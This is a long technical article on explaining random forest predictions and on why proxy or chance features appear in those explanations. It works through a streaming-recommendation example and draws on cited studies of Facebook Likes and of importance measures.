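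They also report that ordinary majority reasons were mostly slightly shorter than sufficient reasons. This is odd, because majority reasons can include irrelevant conditions, and a shortest sufficient reason can never be longer than a shortest majority reason. The result probably arose because, for each case, they ran the majority deletion 50 times in random orders and kept the shortest result, but they describe no such repetition for sufficient reasons.

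These guarantees apply to forests that predict by majority vote. Audemard and colleagues trained their forests with scikit-learn, which averages the trees' probabilities instead. They also limited the trees to a depth of eight, so some leaves may have contained both outcomes. A reason that fixes most of the votes may therefore not fix scikit-learn's prediction.

### What would change the result

Someone denied a loan based on a forest's prediction may care less about why than about which changes would have led to approval. A *counterfactual* is a set of changes to the case that flips the prediction, none of them unnecessary. Ana has two counterfactuals, giving up space films or giving up nature series. Ben has one, giving up baking shows.

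A counterfactual has to make every sufficient reason for the decision false. The viewer who likes all three kinds of programme has two such reasons, "likes baking" and "likes space and nature", so they would lose the recommendation only if they gave up baking and at least one of the other two. "Because you like baking shows" is a true and sufficient reason for this viewer, but people could easily take it to mean that giving up baking alone would end the recommendation, which it wouldn't.

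For a single tree, counterfactuals are also much easier to list than sufficient reasons. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that a computer can find all the counterfactuals in polynomial time, whereas there can be too many sufficient reasons to write down. In one tree, a single image of a handwritten digit had about 482 billion sufficient reasons, some with little in common. When there are that many, the features that appear in every sufficient reason might be a better summary, and they are quick to find for one tree.

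Listing everything for a forest is harder. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) does it by converting the forest into one logical formula, stored as a circuit. The method starts with a formula for each tree that is true when the tree votes "yes". A sorting network then compares the formulas in pairs and replaces each pair with two new formulas, one that is true when at least one of the pair is true and one that is true when both are. After enough comparisons, the second output is true exactly when at least two trees vote "yes", the third when at least three do, and so on.

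For Ana's forest, the second output simplifies to

$$B \lor (S \land N),$$

or "likes baking, or likes both space films and nature series". This one line gives the same predictions as the three trees. From a formula like this, Ji and Darwiche can derive all of a case's sufficient reasons and all the shortest ways to flip its prediction.

Their method also handles linked thresholds by treating a numeric feature as a single variable whose values are intervals, such as "20 or under", "21 to 30" and "over 30". Reasons can then cover a range of values. In one of their examples, a tree classifies an overweight patient over 55 with blood type A as susceptible to a disease. Age and blood type are enough for that result, and the more general version of the reason also includes blood type B, which would have led to the same result.

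The drawback is that the circuit that makes all this easy can be slow to build. Ji and Darwiche used 19 data sets, with trees at most four tests deep and between 9 and 100 trees per forest. Building the circuit took from half a second to 53 minutes for each outcome class. After that, listing every sufficient reason took less than a second per case on 15 of the data sets. The slowest was a radar data set with 34 features, where cases had an average of 761 sufficient reasons and listing them took 77 seconds. On every data set, the average number of features that had to change to flip a prediction was less than two.

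*Answer set programming* is a more flexible way to search for explanations. The programmer writes rules that define a valid explanation, and a general-purpose solver looks for solutions. Adding a constraint, such as a feature that must not appear, takes only another rule. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) compares this approach with PyXAI, a package based on SAT solvers, on 20 data sets, using forests of 100 trees and a limit of 100 seconds per case.

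| Task | PyXAI finished | Answer set programming finished |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | 100% | 57.7% |
| One majority reason | 100% | 98.7% |
| One counterfactual | 60.8% | 100% |
| All counterfactuals | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| All majority reasons | 0.4% | 6.4% |

When answer set programming could list all the majority reasons, they were often very long, averaging about 14 conditions on a data set about reoffending and 213 on one about the passengers of the *Titanic*. Each condition is one threshold test, so a single feature can account for many of them, but a rule with 213 conditions is still too long to serve as an explanation. The program that Takemura and colleagues give for counterfactuals also lets each threshold flip independently, so it could produce an impossible change, such as making a 35-year-old no longer over 20 but still over 30.

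### Rules built from whole paths

Other methods skip the logical search and work with whole paths. One of these, *LionForests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2020), takes the paths of the trees that voted for the predicted outcome and finds, for each feature, the range of values that all those paths allow. If one path requires a value of at most 0.6, another a value between 0.469 and 0.6, and a third a value between 0 and 1, the shared range is 0.469 to 0.6. As long as every feature stays within its range, those trees will vote the same way.

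With many paths, the rule names many features and the ranges become narrow. Mollas and colleagues think narrow ranges make a model look unreliable, so they remove paths while keeping those from more than half of the trees. To choose which features to keep, they first use *association rules*, a technique for finding things that tend to occur together. The confidence of a rule such as "paths that test feature 1 also test feature 3" is the share of paths testing feature 1 that also test feature 3. They begin with the rule with the lowest confidence and keep the features on its left-hand side, because many paths use those features without the ones on the right-hand side.

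In their example, five trees all vote for the same class. Two of their paths use features 1, 2 and 4, and the others use 1, 3 and 4; 3 and 4; and 4 alone. Keeping only feature 4 leaves one complete path. Adding feature 1 doesn't complete any more, but adding feature 3 as well brings the total to three of the five paths, a majority. The method can then drop feature 2 and the two paths that need it. If this step doesn't remove enough, the method clusters similar paths and then drops some at random.

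The result is close to a majority reason, but LionForests removes whole paths and leaves redundant conditions in the paths it keeps. Ana got her recommendation by two votes out of three, so LionForests can't remove either of the two paths that voted for it, and her rule would still include not liking baking shows. A later version, in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2021), calculates the smallest number of paths the rule must keep. It also handles forests that predict numbers or more than two classes.

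Taking conditions from the forest's own paths doesn't guarantee that the combined rule is true of the forest. In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) call their explanations faithful by design because all the conditions come from inside the model. From the trees that voted for the prediction, they select those with the best trade-offs between accuracy, path length and the path's performance on test data, then merge the conditions on those paths. When trees have different upper limits for the same feature, such as 10, 140 and 250, they keep the loosest, 250. A case with a value of 200 satisfies the merged rule but exceeds the limits in two of the three trees.

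The selected trees don't have to be a majority either, and the rules often gave the wrong class. With 10 trees, 66% to 82% of the cases that matched a rule had the class it gave, depending on the data set. With 100 or 1,000 trees, the range was 39% to 79%.

Allana and colleagues wanted explanations for forests trained with *differential privacy*, which adds enough randomness that an outsider can learn very little about whether any one person's record was in the training data. Strong privacy settings made their explanations even less accurate. Any calculation that uses only the finished private forest keeps the same privacy guarantee. A majority reason calculated from its trees would therefore be just as private, and would also be true of the forest's votes.

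### One tree in place of the forest

All the methods so far explain one prediction at a time. A developer who wants an overview of the forest might prefer a single tree that imitates it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a way to grow such a tree. At each node, the method generates artificial cases that satisfy all the tests leading to that node, runs the forest on them, and chooses the next test that best separates the forest's predictions. An ordinary tree soon runs out of training cases as it gets deeper, but this method can always generate more.

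On a breast cancer data set, their tree's agreement with a random forest had an F1 score of 0.957, where 1 means the two always agree. On a prostate cancer data set, the score was 0.900. An ordinary tree-growing method scored 0.945 on the breast cancer data and 0.818 on the prostate cancer data.

They also tested whether people could read the result. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a 31-node tree extracted from a forest that predicted diabetes risk, and about a shorter list of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. The students did better with the tree. On a question about which parts of the model applied to a certain group of patients, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. The study shows that people with this training can follow a fairly large tree. But the forest was poor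 at predicting diabetes, with an F1 score of 0.24, so understanding it perfectly wouldn't have taught the students much about the disease.

A tree that agrees with the forest on most cases can still disagree with it on the case being explained. Tree 3, which tests only whether a viewer likes baking, agrees with Ana's forest on seven of the eight possible viewers, but not on Ana. If the streaming service used Tree 3 to explain its recommendations, it would have to explain her "yes" with a tree that outputs "no". A larger tree could match the forest exactly by testing baking, then space, then nature, but Ana's path through it would again begin with "does not like baking".

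Extracted trees also vary from one run to the next. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest, using 2,000 artificial cases per test, and found that an average of 52% of the corresponding nodes in any two trees matched. With 20,000 cases per test, the average was 67%.

An *artificial representative tree* is built to be more stable. It uses only tests that occur in the forest, adding at each step the one that brings the new tree closest, on average, to the forest's trees. "Closest" can mean making similar predictions or using similar features. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) compared these trees with ordinary decision trees on 21 data sets with numerical outcomes. On almost all of them, the features used in the artificial trees varied less between training runs. Accuracy was similar on most data sets, and ordinary trees were slightly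 more accurate on some.

They use the tree to replace the forest, though, and compare its predictions with the real outcomes rather than with the forest's predictions. The tree's paths explain the tree's predictions, apart from any redundant conditions, but the results don't show how well the tree would explain the forest's.

### Which method to use

| Need | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A fast reason from a large forest | Majority reason | Fixes the vote, but may include irrelevant conditions |
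| A reason with nothing to spare | Sufficient reason, with a SAT solver and linked thresholds | Fixes the vote, and every condition is necessary |
| All reasons and shortest changes, for many cases from a small forest | Circuit | Complete and exact |
| One counterfactual, or special constraints on the explanation | Answer set programming | Exact if the rules link the thresholds, but may run out of time |
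| Ranges for numeric features, without a solver | LionForests | Fixes the vote within the ranges, but keeps redundant conditions |
| An overview of the whole forest | Extracted tree | Agrees with the forest on most cases, with no promise about any one of them |
| A readable model to use instead of the forest | Artificial representative tree | True of its own predictions only |

For most users who ask about a single prediction, it makes sense to compute a majority reason first and then use the solver to delete any conditions that aren't needed to guarantee the forest's prediction. The majority reason is much shorter than a full description of the case, so the solver has fewer deletions to check.

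Deleting redundant conditions removed the one odd item from Ana's reason, her dislike of baking shows. It does not change Ben's reason, which has only one condition.

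## Why unrelated features appear in the reasons

The computer put the baking test in Ben's trees because it helped separate viewers who liked the documentary from those who didn't. A test can do that even if baking doesn't affect interest in the sea. The two tastes may have a common cause, baking may be a *stand-in feature* for something the tree could not use at that point, or the overlap may be a coincidence in the training data.

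### Two tastes with a common cause

Suppose the service has 1,000 viewers, half of them over 50. Among the over-50s, 60% like baking shows and 60% like the documentary. Among the rest, 20% like each. Within each age group, viewers are equally likely to like the documentary whether or not they like baking shows.

| Group | Viewers | Like the documentary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50, like baking | 300 | 180 | 60% |
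| Over 50, don't like baking | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 50 or under, like baking | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 or under, don't like baking | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All who like baking | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All who don't | 600 | 200 | 33% |

Within each age group, baking fans are no more likely than anyone else to like the documentary. Across all viewers, they are 1.5 times as likely to like it, because 75% of baking fans are over 50, compared with 33% of other viewers.

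If the service doesn't record age, a test on baking still lowers the average Gini impurity slightly, from 0.48 to 0.467, and the training algorithm will choose it if no other test does better. A test on age would lower the impurity to 0.40, and a baking test after that would not lower it further.

In this table, half of baking fans like the documentary, which would be a tie in a vote. But only 40% of all viewers like it, so a service that recommends it to people with an above-average chance of liking it would recommend it to Ben. Among viewers who share several such tastes, a majority can like the documentary. Suppose crime dramas have the same age pattern as baking shows. Of the people who like both, 90% are over 50 and 56% like the documentary. With five such tastes, the share who like it rises to almost 60%, which is the share among people known to be over 50. The five tastes together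 therefore predict whether a viewer will like the documentary nearly as well as a record of the viewer's age, and any of them can appear in a reason.

Companies have a motive to use seemingly unrelated features. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes a firm that wants to show an advertisement to people over 50. Not all Facebook users share their age, so the firm predicts it from the pages they have liked.

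A common cause can also produce a reason that sounds sensible. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) describes research in which hospitals with more complications after surgery also had more deaths. The correlation disappeared once the researchers took the severity of the patients' illnesses into account, because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. A tree that used complications to predict deaths would be using the same kind of pattern as Ben's trees, but people would probably accept its reason because complications seem like a natural cause of death.

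### Curly fries and intelligence

The best-known real example comes from Facebook. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality. The data covered 55,814 different Likes, which are public endorsements of pages or other content, with an average of 170 per person.

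Kosinski and colleagues compressed the Likes into 100 components, each a weighted combination of Likes. They then used regression to predict personal traits from the components and tested the predictions on people left out of the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age and 0.39 for intelligence, so the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in intelligence scores. Only 1,350 of the volunteers had taken the intelligence test.

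The best predictors of high intelligence included Facebook Likes for "Thunderstorms", "Science", the television programme *The Colbert Report* and "Curly Fries". Kosinski and colleagues note that curly fries have no obvious connection to intelligence. Their model was not a random forest, but a forest trained on the same data could use the same associations.

Such features matter partly because the obvious ones are rare. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group. For the rest, the model had to rely on popular but only weakly informative pages, such as Britney Spears's.

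The computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck offered an explanation in a talk, *the curly fry conundrum* (2014). People tend to have friends who resemble them. If someone intelligent started the curly fries page, or was among the first to like it, it would have spread through that person's friends, who were probably intelligent too, and then to their friends. Belonging to the same social circle would be the common cause, and the page's subject would be irrelevant. Golbeck presented this as a hypothesis, and it would be hard to test without knowing how the page spread.

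If Golbeck is right, the association could easily break. Abel reports in a news story, *Liking curly fries could indicate high intelligence, study finds*, that the number of people who liked the page rose steeply after the study came out, and suggests that some of them wanted to look clever. A model trained on the old data would still have treated the Like as a sign of intelligence.

Later studies support the idea that Likes can predict traits, though usually not strongly. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, repeated the modelling on 164,883 users of the same application, so the sample was not independent. They calculated that a person would have to hide an average of 7.5 of their couple of hundred Likes to drop out of the top 10% of predicted scores for a trait, averaged over 23 traits.

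If a trait affects many of a person's tastes, people who have it should need to hide more Likes than people wrongly predicted to have it. That was true for 20 of the 23 traits, and the averages were 9.9 and 5.6 Likes. High intelligence was an exception, because people with an IQ of at least 130 needed to hide only 3.4 Likes, compared with 7.3 for those wrongly placed in the top group. The model may therefore have had little evidence for high intelligence even when its prediction was correct.

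Hiding a few Likes doesn't work for long, because there are so many other stand-ins. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) also used myPersonality data. Users whom the model classed as Republican had to hide an average of six Likes to avoid that classification. But based on a later snapshot of their Likes, the model would have targeted more than 80% of these users again.

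Age and other demographic facts are not always the common cause. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) compared the personalities of 601 Italian Facebook users with ten years of their Likes. The correlations were small, with the strongest averaging about 0.15 in size, but they hardly changed after controlling for age, gender and education. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) found that Likes and status updates predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding them to a range of socio-demographic facts explained a further 6 to 16% of the variation in income. Some odd tastes would therefore still improve predictions even if users gave their ages.

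### Stand-ins and feature subsampling

Even where age is the whole explanation, recording it would not remove baking from the reasons. Because of feature subsampling, each node considers only a few randomly selected features. With 100 features and 10 candidates per node, age is available at the root of only 10% of the trees. The other trees split on the best of their 10 candidates.

Suppose five tastes can stand in for age. With $M$ features, $m$ candidates per node and $k$ stand-ins, the chance that a root has at least one stand-in among its candidates, but not age itself, is

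$$P = \left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right) - \frac{\binom{M-k-1}{m}}{\binom{M}{m}}.$$

The first term is the chance that age is missing, and the second is the chance that age and all the stand-ins are missing. Here the difference is 0.900 − 0.522, or about 38%. If age is the best test whenever it is available, and the stand-ins are the next best, stand-ins will be at the root of almost four times as many trees as age.

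| Candidates per node | Age available | Stand-in available, but not age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% |
| 50 | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |

More stand-ins for age make the imbalance worse. With 20 stand-ins and 10 candidate features per node, 82% of root nodes can split on a stand-in but not on age. A streaming service that records thousands of tastes could easily have 20 that vary with age.

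The two kinds of tree also produce different paths. After a test on age, baking adds nothing, so there is no good reason to test it. Age is still useful after a test on baking, because older viewers in both branches are more likely to enjoy the documentary, so a path that starts with baking may also test age. Deleting redundant conditions can remove baking from such a path if age alone determines the tree's vote, but it can't remove baking if the tree never tested age.

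Trees can even choose a stand-in, a feature that is only correlated with influential ones, over a feature that has a real effect. Strobl and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of twelve features plus noise. The first four features had correlations of 0.9 with one another and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were uncorrelated, and two had weights of −5. The fourth feature had no effect of its own, but when trees could choose among several features, they put it at the root more often than either feature with a weight of −5.

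*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) uses the same design and explains why. A root test considers one feature at a time, so it can't separate that feature's own effect from the effects of features correlated with it. The fourth feature picks up 90% of the effects of the first three, or 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, which is more than twice the size of a weight of −5. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.79, compared with −0.36 for the features with a weight of −5. A feature correlated with several important ones can therefore look more important than a feature that affects the outcome itself.

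The advantage shrinks further down the tree, where earlier tests have already used much of the shared information. Nicodemus and colleagues found that, across all the tests in their forests, trees chose the strong uncorrelated features slightly more often, because the correlated ones competed with each other for the same places. Strobl and colleagues had found that some preference for the correlated features remained, and Nicodemus and colleagues attributed the difference to settings that control tree depth. When none of the twelve features affected the outcome, the correlated ones had no advantage even at the root, because there was no influential feature for them to stand in for.

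### Why forests keep feature subsampling

If age were the best single test, letting every tree consider all 100 features would put age at every root. But it would also bring back the shared errors that feature subsampling is meant to reduce. Varying the training cases is not enough to prevent these errors, because O'Connell proves that trees tend to find similar rules even when they have no training cases in common.

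Strobl and colleagues note that considering a random subset of features at each split, with the usual subset size of the square root of the total number, has often given the best accuracy in practice. Subsampling also lets trees split on features that would otherwise always be passed over for a stronger one, and some of these are useful in combination with others. Revelas and colleagues found that subsampling tends to help when features are correlated. Correlated features can also stand in for one another, so the data sets that benefit most from subsampling may also produce the most puzzling reasons.

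Subsampling also makes predictions more stable. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, measure this by removing one feature, retraining the model and squaring the change in its prediction, then averaging over all the features. In the simplest case, each model in a very large collection draws its features only once, at random. If there are $d$ features, each model gets a share $q$ of them, and predictions lie between 0 and 1, then

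$$\text{average squared change} \le \frac{1}{4(d-1)}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With 100 features and 10 per model, the limit is 0.00028, which corresponds to a typical change of at most 1.7 percentage points. With 50 per model, the limit on the typical change rises to 5 points.

A random forest draws new candidate features at every node, which makes the analysis harder. Ma and Sun show that the factor $q/(1-q)$ also appears in the limit for repeated draws, so drawing fewer features still gives a stronger guarantee, but the limit grows with the number of draws. They analyse a simplified forest that always cuts the chosen feature's range at its midpoint, whereas ordinary forests choose their cut-off points from the data.

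Stand-ins probably account for some of this stability. If a forest already relies partly on baking and crime dramas, its predictions will change less when age is missing. A developer who increased the number of candidates to get more sensible reasons might lose both accuracy and stability.

### Chance overlaps

A *chance overlap* has no common cause. Suppose the service also records whether people like 1,000 other titles, all unrelated to the documentary. An irrelevant title passes a statistical test at the 1% level by accident 1% of the time, so about ten of these titles will pass. The chance that none will is roughly 1 in 23,000.

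These chance correlations are fairly harmless at the root. With 1,000 viewers, a title passes the test if its correlation with liking the documentary is stronger than about 0.08. The correlation for baking in the age table is 0.17, so real patterns will usually be stronger than chance ones. In a node with only 30 viewers, the threshold is about 0.46. About ten irrelevant titles still pass, but their correlations are now much stronger than the one for baking at the root.

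With even fewer viewers, an irrelevant title can separate the two outcomes perfectly. If half of people like a title, the chance that it separates $n$ viewers perfectly is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, because it can match the outcomes exactly or be their exact opposite. The table gives the chance that at least one title does this. The middle column assumes scikit-learn's default of 31 candidates per node for 1,000 features.

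| Viewers left at the node | With 31 candidates | With all 1,000 titles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.006% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 6% | 86% |
| 6 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 98% | nearly 100% |

Breiman's procedure grows trees to full size, so many paths end in nodes this small. When only four viewers remain to be separated, some title will almost always separate them, and that title becomes a condition on the path. The last few conditions on a long path are therefore the most likely to be accidental. Feature subsampling helps a little because each split is chosen from fewer titles.

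Features with many possible cut-off points have more chances to fit the data by accident. A yes/no feature allows one test, whereas "minutes watched last month" could allow a different test between every pair of neighbouring values. Strobl and colleagues point to this repeated testing as one source of bias in importance scores based on Gini impurity. It also helps explain why standard trees favour such features, a tendency Epifanio noted.

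Voting reduces the harm that accidental conditions do to the predictions. Trees built from different samples and candidate features have different accidental conditions, and many of their effects cancel out. These conditions still appear in the reasons, because a direct reason joins all the conditions from the trees that voted for the outcome.

The link between liking curly fries and intelligence may also have been due to chance. If none of the 55,814 Likes were related to intelligence, about 560 would still pass a significance test at the 1% level. The correlation of 0.39 was measured on people left out of the training data, so the model's predictions as a whole reflected a real pattern, but this doesn't show that every Like on the list of best predictors would also predict intelligence in a new sample.

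### How correlation distorts importance scores

Developers often try to find out which features matter by computing an importance score for each feature across the whole forest. The standard score is *permutation importance*, the average drop in a tree's accuracy when that feature's values are shuffled among the cases left out of the tree's training sample.

Testing on the cases left out of the training sample works well against chance overlaps, because a coincidence in the sample is unlikely to recur in those cases. Nicodemus and colleagues found that when no feature in their simulation affected the outcome, the scores for correlated features were only negligibly inflated. Correlation causes more trouble when some features do matter, because importance can be assigned to the wrong feature or divided among several.

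Tree 3 in Ben's forest, which tests only baking, shows how a feature can be rated important because it stands in for another. The tree is right for about 60% of the 1,000 viewers in the age table. Shuffling the baking answers lowers this to 52%, so baking gets an importance of 0.08, although it makes no difference within either age group.

Dilution has the opposite effect, making a relevant feature look less important. Suppose shuffling age would lower a forest's accuracy by 10 percentage points. If we add four exact copies of age, so that each tree uses one of the five at random, shuffling one copy affects only a fifth of the trees, and each copy gets an importance of about 2 points. An unrelated feature worth 3 points would then rank first. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* mentions an example from prostate cancer research, where genes could look unimportant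 because different combinations of them gave the same prediction. Explanations of single predictions have a similar problem. A viewer's list of reasons may contain many small contributions from tastes that vary with age, when one large contribution would be clearer.

Strobl and colleagues proposed *conditional* permutation importance to correct the misplaced credit. It shuffles a feature's values only among cases that are similar in the features correlated with it. If we shuffle baking separately among the over-50s and the rest, Tree 3 still gives the correct prediction for 60% of viewers, so baking's importance falls to zero.

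In their simulation, this brought the scores much closer to the true weights. The fourth feature, whose weight was 0, still scored too high, but by much less than before. The change was smaller in real data about which short protein fragments bind to a target. One property rose from eleventh place to seventh, passing two others whose scores had been raised by their correlation with influential features.

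The correction groups similar cases using the cut-off points that each tree uses for the correlated features. If a tree never tests age, the method can't compare people of similar ages in that tree, and if the service doesn't record age, it can't do so in any tree. Debeer and Strobl (2020) later revised the method in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* and added a threshold that controls how conditional the scores are.

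They made it adjustable because neither version is correct for every purpose. In a letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, Strobl and other statisticians write that giving high importance to a feature with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", though it may surprise people used to regression. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage in genetics, where a marker close to the relevant gene can help researchers find that gene.

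The conditional score could be seriously misleading as an explanation of Ben's recommendation. Shuffling baking within the age groups leaves Tree 3's accuracy unchanged, but it changes the prediction for about 40% of viewers. The score is zero because baking adds no information about the documentary once we know a viewer's age, even though baking is the only thing the tree tests.

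## Checking what a strange reason means

Ben's paths would contain the same test on baking whether baking was a proxy for age or matched the documentary only by chance. To find out which, an analyst has to alter something, such as the training data or the list of features, and see how the forest and its reasons change.

| What the strange reason may be | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
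| An error in the explanation | Recompute the reason by an exact method | The forest reaches the same prediction without the feature |
| A chance overlap | Retrain on resampled data, then check new cases | The feature returns in only some of the forests, and new cases don't show the association |
| Half of a combination | Measure the feature's effect separately for cases with and without a second feature | The effect occurs in one group only, or changes direction |
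| A stand-in | Hold the suspected common cause fixed, and remove the feature alone and then with its group | The association vanishes, and accuracy falls much further when the whole group goes |
| A stable pattern that is unsafe to act on | Ask what produced the outcomes, and whether the planned decision would change it | The feature passes the other tests, but the pattern depends on something the decision would take away |

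### Errors in the explanation or the records

Ben's explanation is correct, because his taste for baking shows is a sufficient reason for his "yes". The oddity must come from the forest or its data.

In a large forest, the analyst can use a solver to check whether the strange feature can be deleted from the reason. If the solver keeps the feature, its counterexample is worth reading because it may describe an impossible case, such as a viewer who is over 30 but not over 20.

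Importance scores based on shuffling have a similar weakness. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffling one column of a data set can create retired children, or people who finished school before they were born. The score then depends partly on the model's predictions for these impossible people. One of their remedies shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. They convert the values to a normal distribution first and convert them back afterwards, which keeps them within the range of the real data. In their example of two features with a correlation of 0.95, this method avoided the points far from any real case that ordinary shuffling produced.

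Some explanation methods also use random numbers, so a reason can change even when the model hasn't. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) measured this variation separately from the variation between models. For each of four courses, it compared five neural networks that differed only in their random seed, then explained a single network five times with different seeds for the explanation method. The feature scores varied far more between networks than between explanations of the same network. When reasons change after retraining, the cause may therefore be the new model rather than the explanation method.

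A strange reason can also come from how the data were recorded. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict deaths from pneumonia and plotted the risk it assigned to each heart rate. The curve's strange shape led them to check the data, where they found no patient with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored both normal and missing values as 0, and 91% of patients had that value. A tree trained on these records could treat a heart rate below 10 as a sign of good health. Inspecting the recorded heart rates would reveal the problem, which retraining the tree could not do.

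### Retraining and new data

Training the forest again with a new seed shows whether it has enough trees. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting importance scores until different seeds give results that don't vary systematically. But a new seed can't reveal a chance overlap in the training data, because every forest trained on that data will learn it.

Resampling the data is a better test, though weaker than it looks. Suppose liking antiques auctions is unrelated to the documentary but barely passes a significance test at the 1% level by chance. The table gives the chance that this title and baking would each pass the same test again. The figures are illustrative, and those for baking assume the association in the age table.

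| Feature | New seed, same data | Resampled data | 1,000 new viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking shows | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Antiques auctions | 100% | 50% | 1% |

The accidental title does so well on resampled data because every resample comes from the same 1,000 viewers, so its correlation varies around the accidental value rather than zero. Stronger coincidences pass even more often, and the strongest of 1,000 unrelated titles would typically pass again in about 79% of resamples. An analyst who counts how often a feature returns should therefore treat a low count as a warning, but needs viewers who weren't in the original data to confirm a feature with a high count.

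A forest's importance scores are much more stable when there are more cases. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 100 random splits of several data sets about students, each using 80% of the students for training. In OULAD, each leading feature's score had a standard deviation of less than 12% of its mean. In a much smaller data set on higher education, the range was 18% to 41%. Any two training sets from the same data set shared about 80% of their students, so scores from entirely new students would probably vary more.

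The analyst can refit the forest many times and record the top few features for the same person's prediction each time. *Local MDI+* (2025) measures stability by counting the different features that appear across these lists, with fewer meaning more stable. If Ben's list always includes baking, that reason is stable. If baking alternates with crime dramas and other tastes common among older viewers, the group is stable even though the individual reasons are not, and the analyst should count how often any member of the group appears.

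Retraining the same kind of model covers only some of the models that would fit the data well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the importance ranking from the single best small tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 trees that were nearly as good. On the "bank" data set, the two rankings had a slightly negative rank correlation (−0.22). Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation to 0.64. On "diabetes", even the single tree reached 0.71. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that the set of good models also changes when the data are resampled, so it recommends varying the data and the model together.

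It helps to test a feature on unused cases from the same period as the training data and on cases from a later period. A feature that matched the outcome only by chance fails on both. One that works on the same-period cases but fails on the later ones reflected a real pattern that has since changed, as the link between curly fries and intelligence may have.

Applying a forest's reasons to a different population is harder still. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), a random forest trained on elite football ranked the features almost identically from one seed to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.990, compared with 0.909 for a neural network. Yet the study found limited transferability from the elite leagues to university football. A university coach could therefore get the same reasons from every retrained forest and still be wrong to rely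 on them.

### Effects that depend on a second feature

Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict whether patients would die of pneumonia. The part of the predicted risk that depended on age and cancer together was highest for the youngest cancer patients and lower for older ones, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, as expected. If the reason given for a young cancer patient's high risk mentioned only age, it would look like a mistake until cancer was added.

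To look for such a combination, the analyst can start with the other conditions on the same paths. For each condition, the analyst can measure the strange feature's effect separately in cases that meet it and cases that don't. TreeSHAP's interaction values can help the analyst choose which pairs of features to try. Ben's reason is sufficient on its own, so it isn't half of a combination.

### Testing for stand-ins

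If baking is a proxy for age, its association with the documentary should disappear among people of similar ages, as it does in the age table. A service that doesn't record age could ask a sample of viewers their ages and make the same comparison.

When there are many features, conditional permutation does this without a separate table for every group. *Party on!* (Strobl, 2009) demonstrates it on artificial data about 200 schoolchildren, whose reading scores depended on their age and whether they were native speakers. Shoe size had no effect on the scores, but older children had bigger feet. Ordinary shuffling gave shoe size an importance of 18.0, compared with 12.6 for being a native speaker. Shuffling only among similar children reduced the importance of shoe size to 1.1 and that of being a native speaker to 11.2.

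Another test is to remove the feature and retrain, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose the service doesn't record age but does record four other tastes, including crime dramas, that vary with age in the same way as baking. In this invented example, the best possible rule based on all five tastes is right for 65.1% of viewers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost from that baseline.

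| Features | Shuffled, same model | Removed, model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Baking alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| All five tastes together | 12.5 | 5.1 |

Removing baking lowers accuracy only slightly because the forest can use the other four tastes instead. Ben's new reason might be that he likes crime dramas. With 1,000 test viewers, the random error in the difference would be about 1.1 points, so the analyst might not notice the drop. That would not mean the original forest made no use of baking.

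Shuffling all five tastes lowers accuracy more than removing them and retraining, because the original forest still relies on the scrambled values. A retrained forest can predict "no" for everyone and be right 60% of the time. Shuffling therefore measures how much the original forest relies on the tastes, while retraining measures how much they add to what the other features can predict.

Neither result shows what the tastes stand for. To test the suspicion about age, the analyst has to add age as a feature. Accuracy then rises to 70%, and removing all five tastes no longer reduces it. If baking had an effect of its own, removing it would still lower accuracy.

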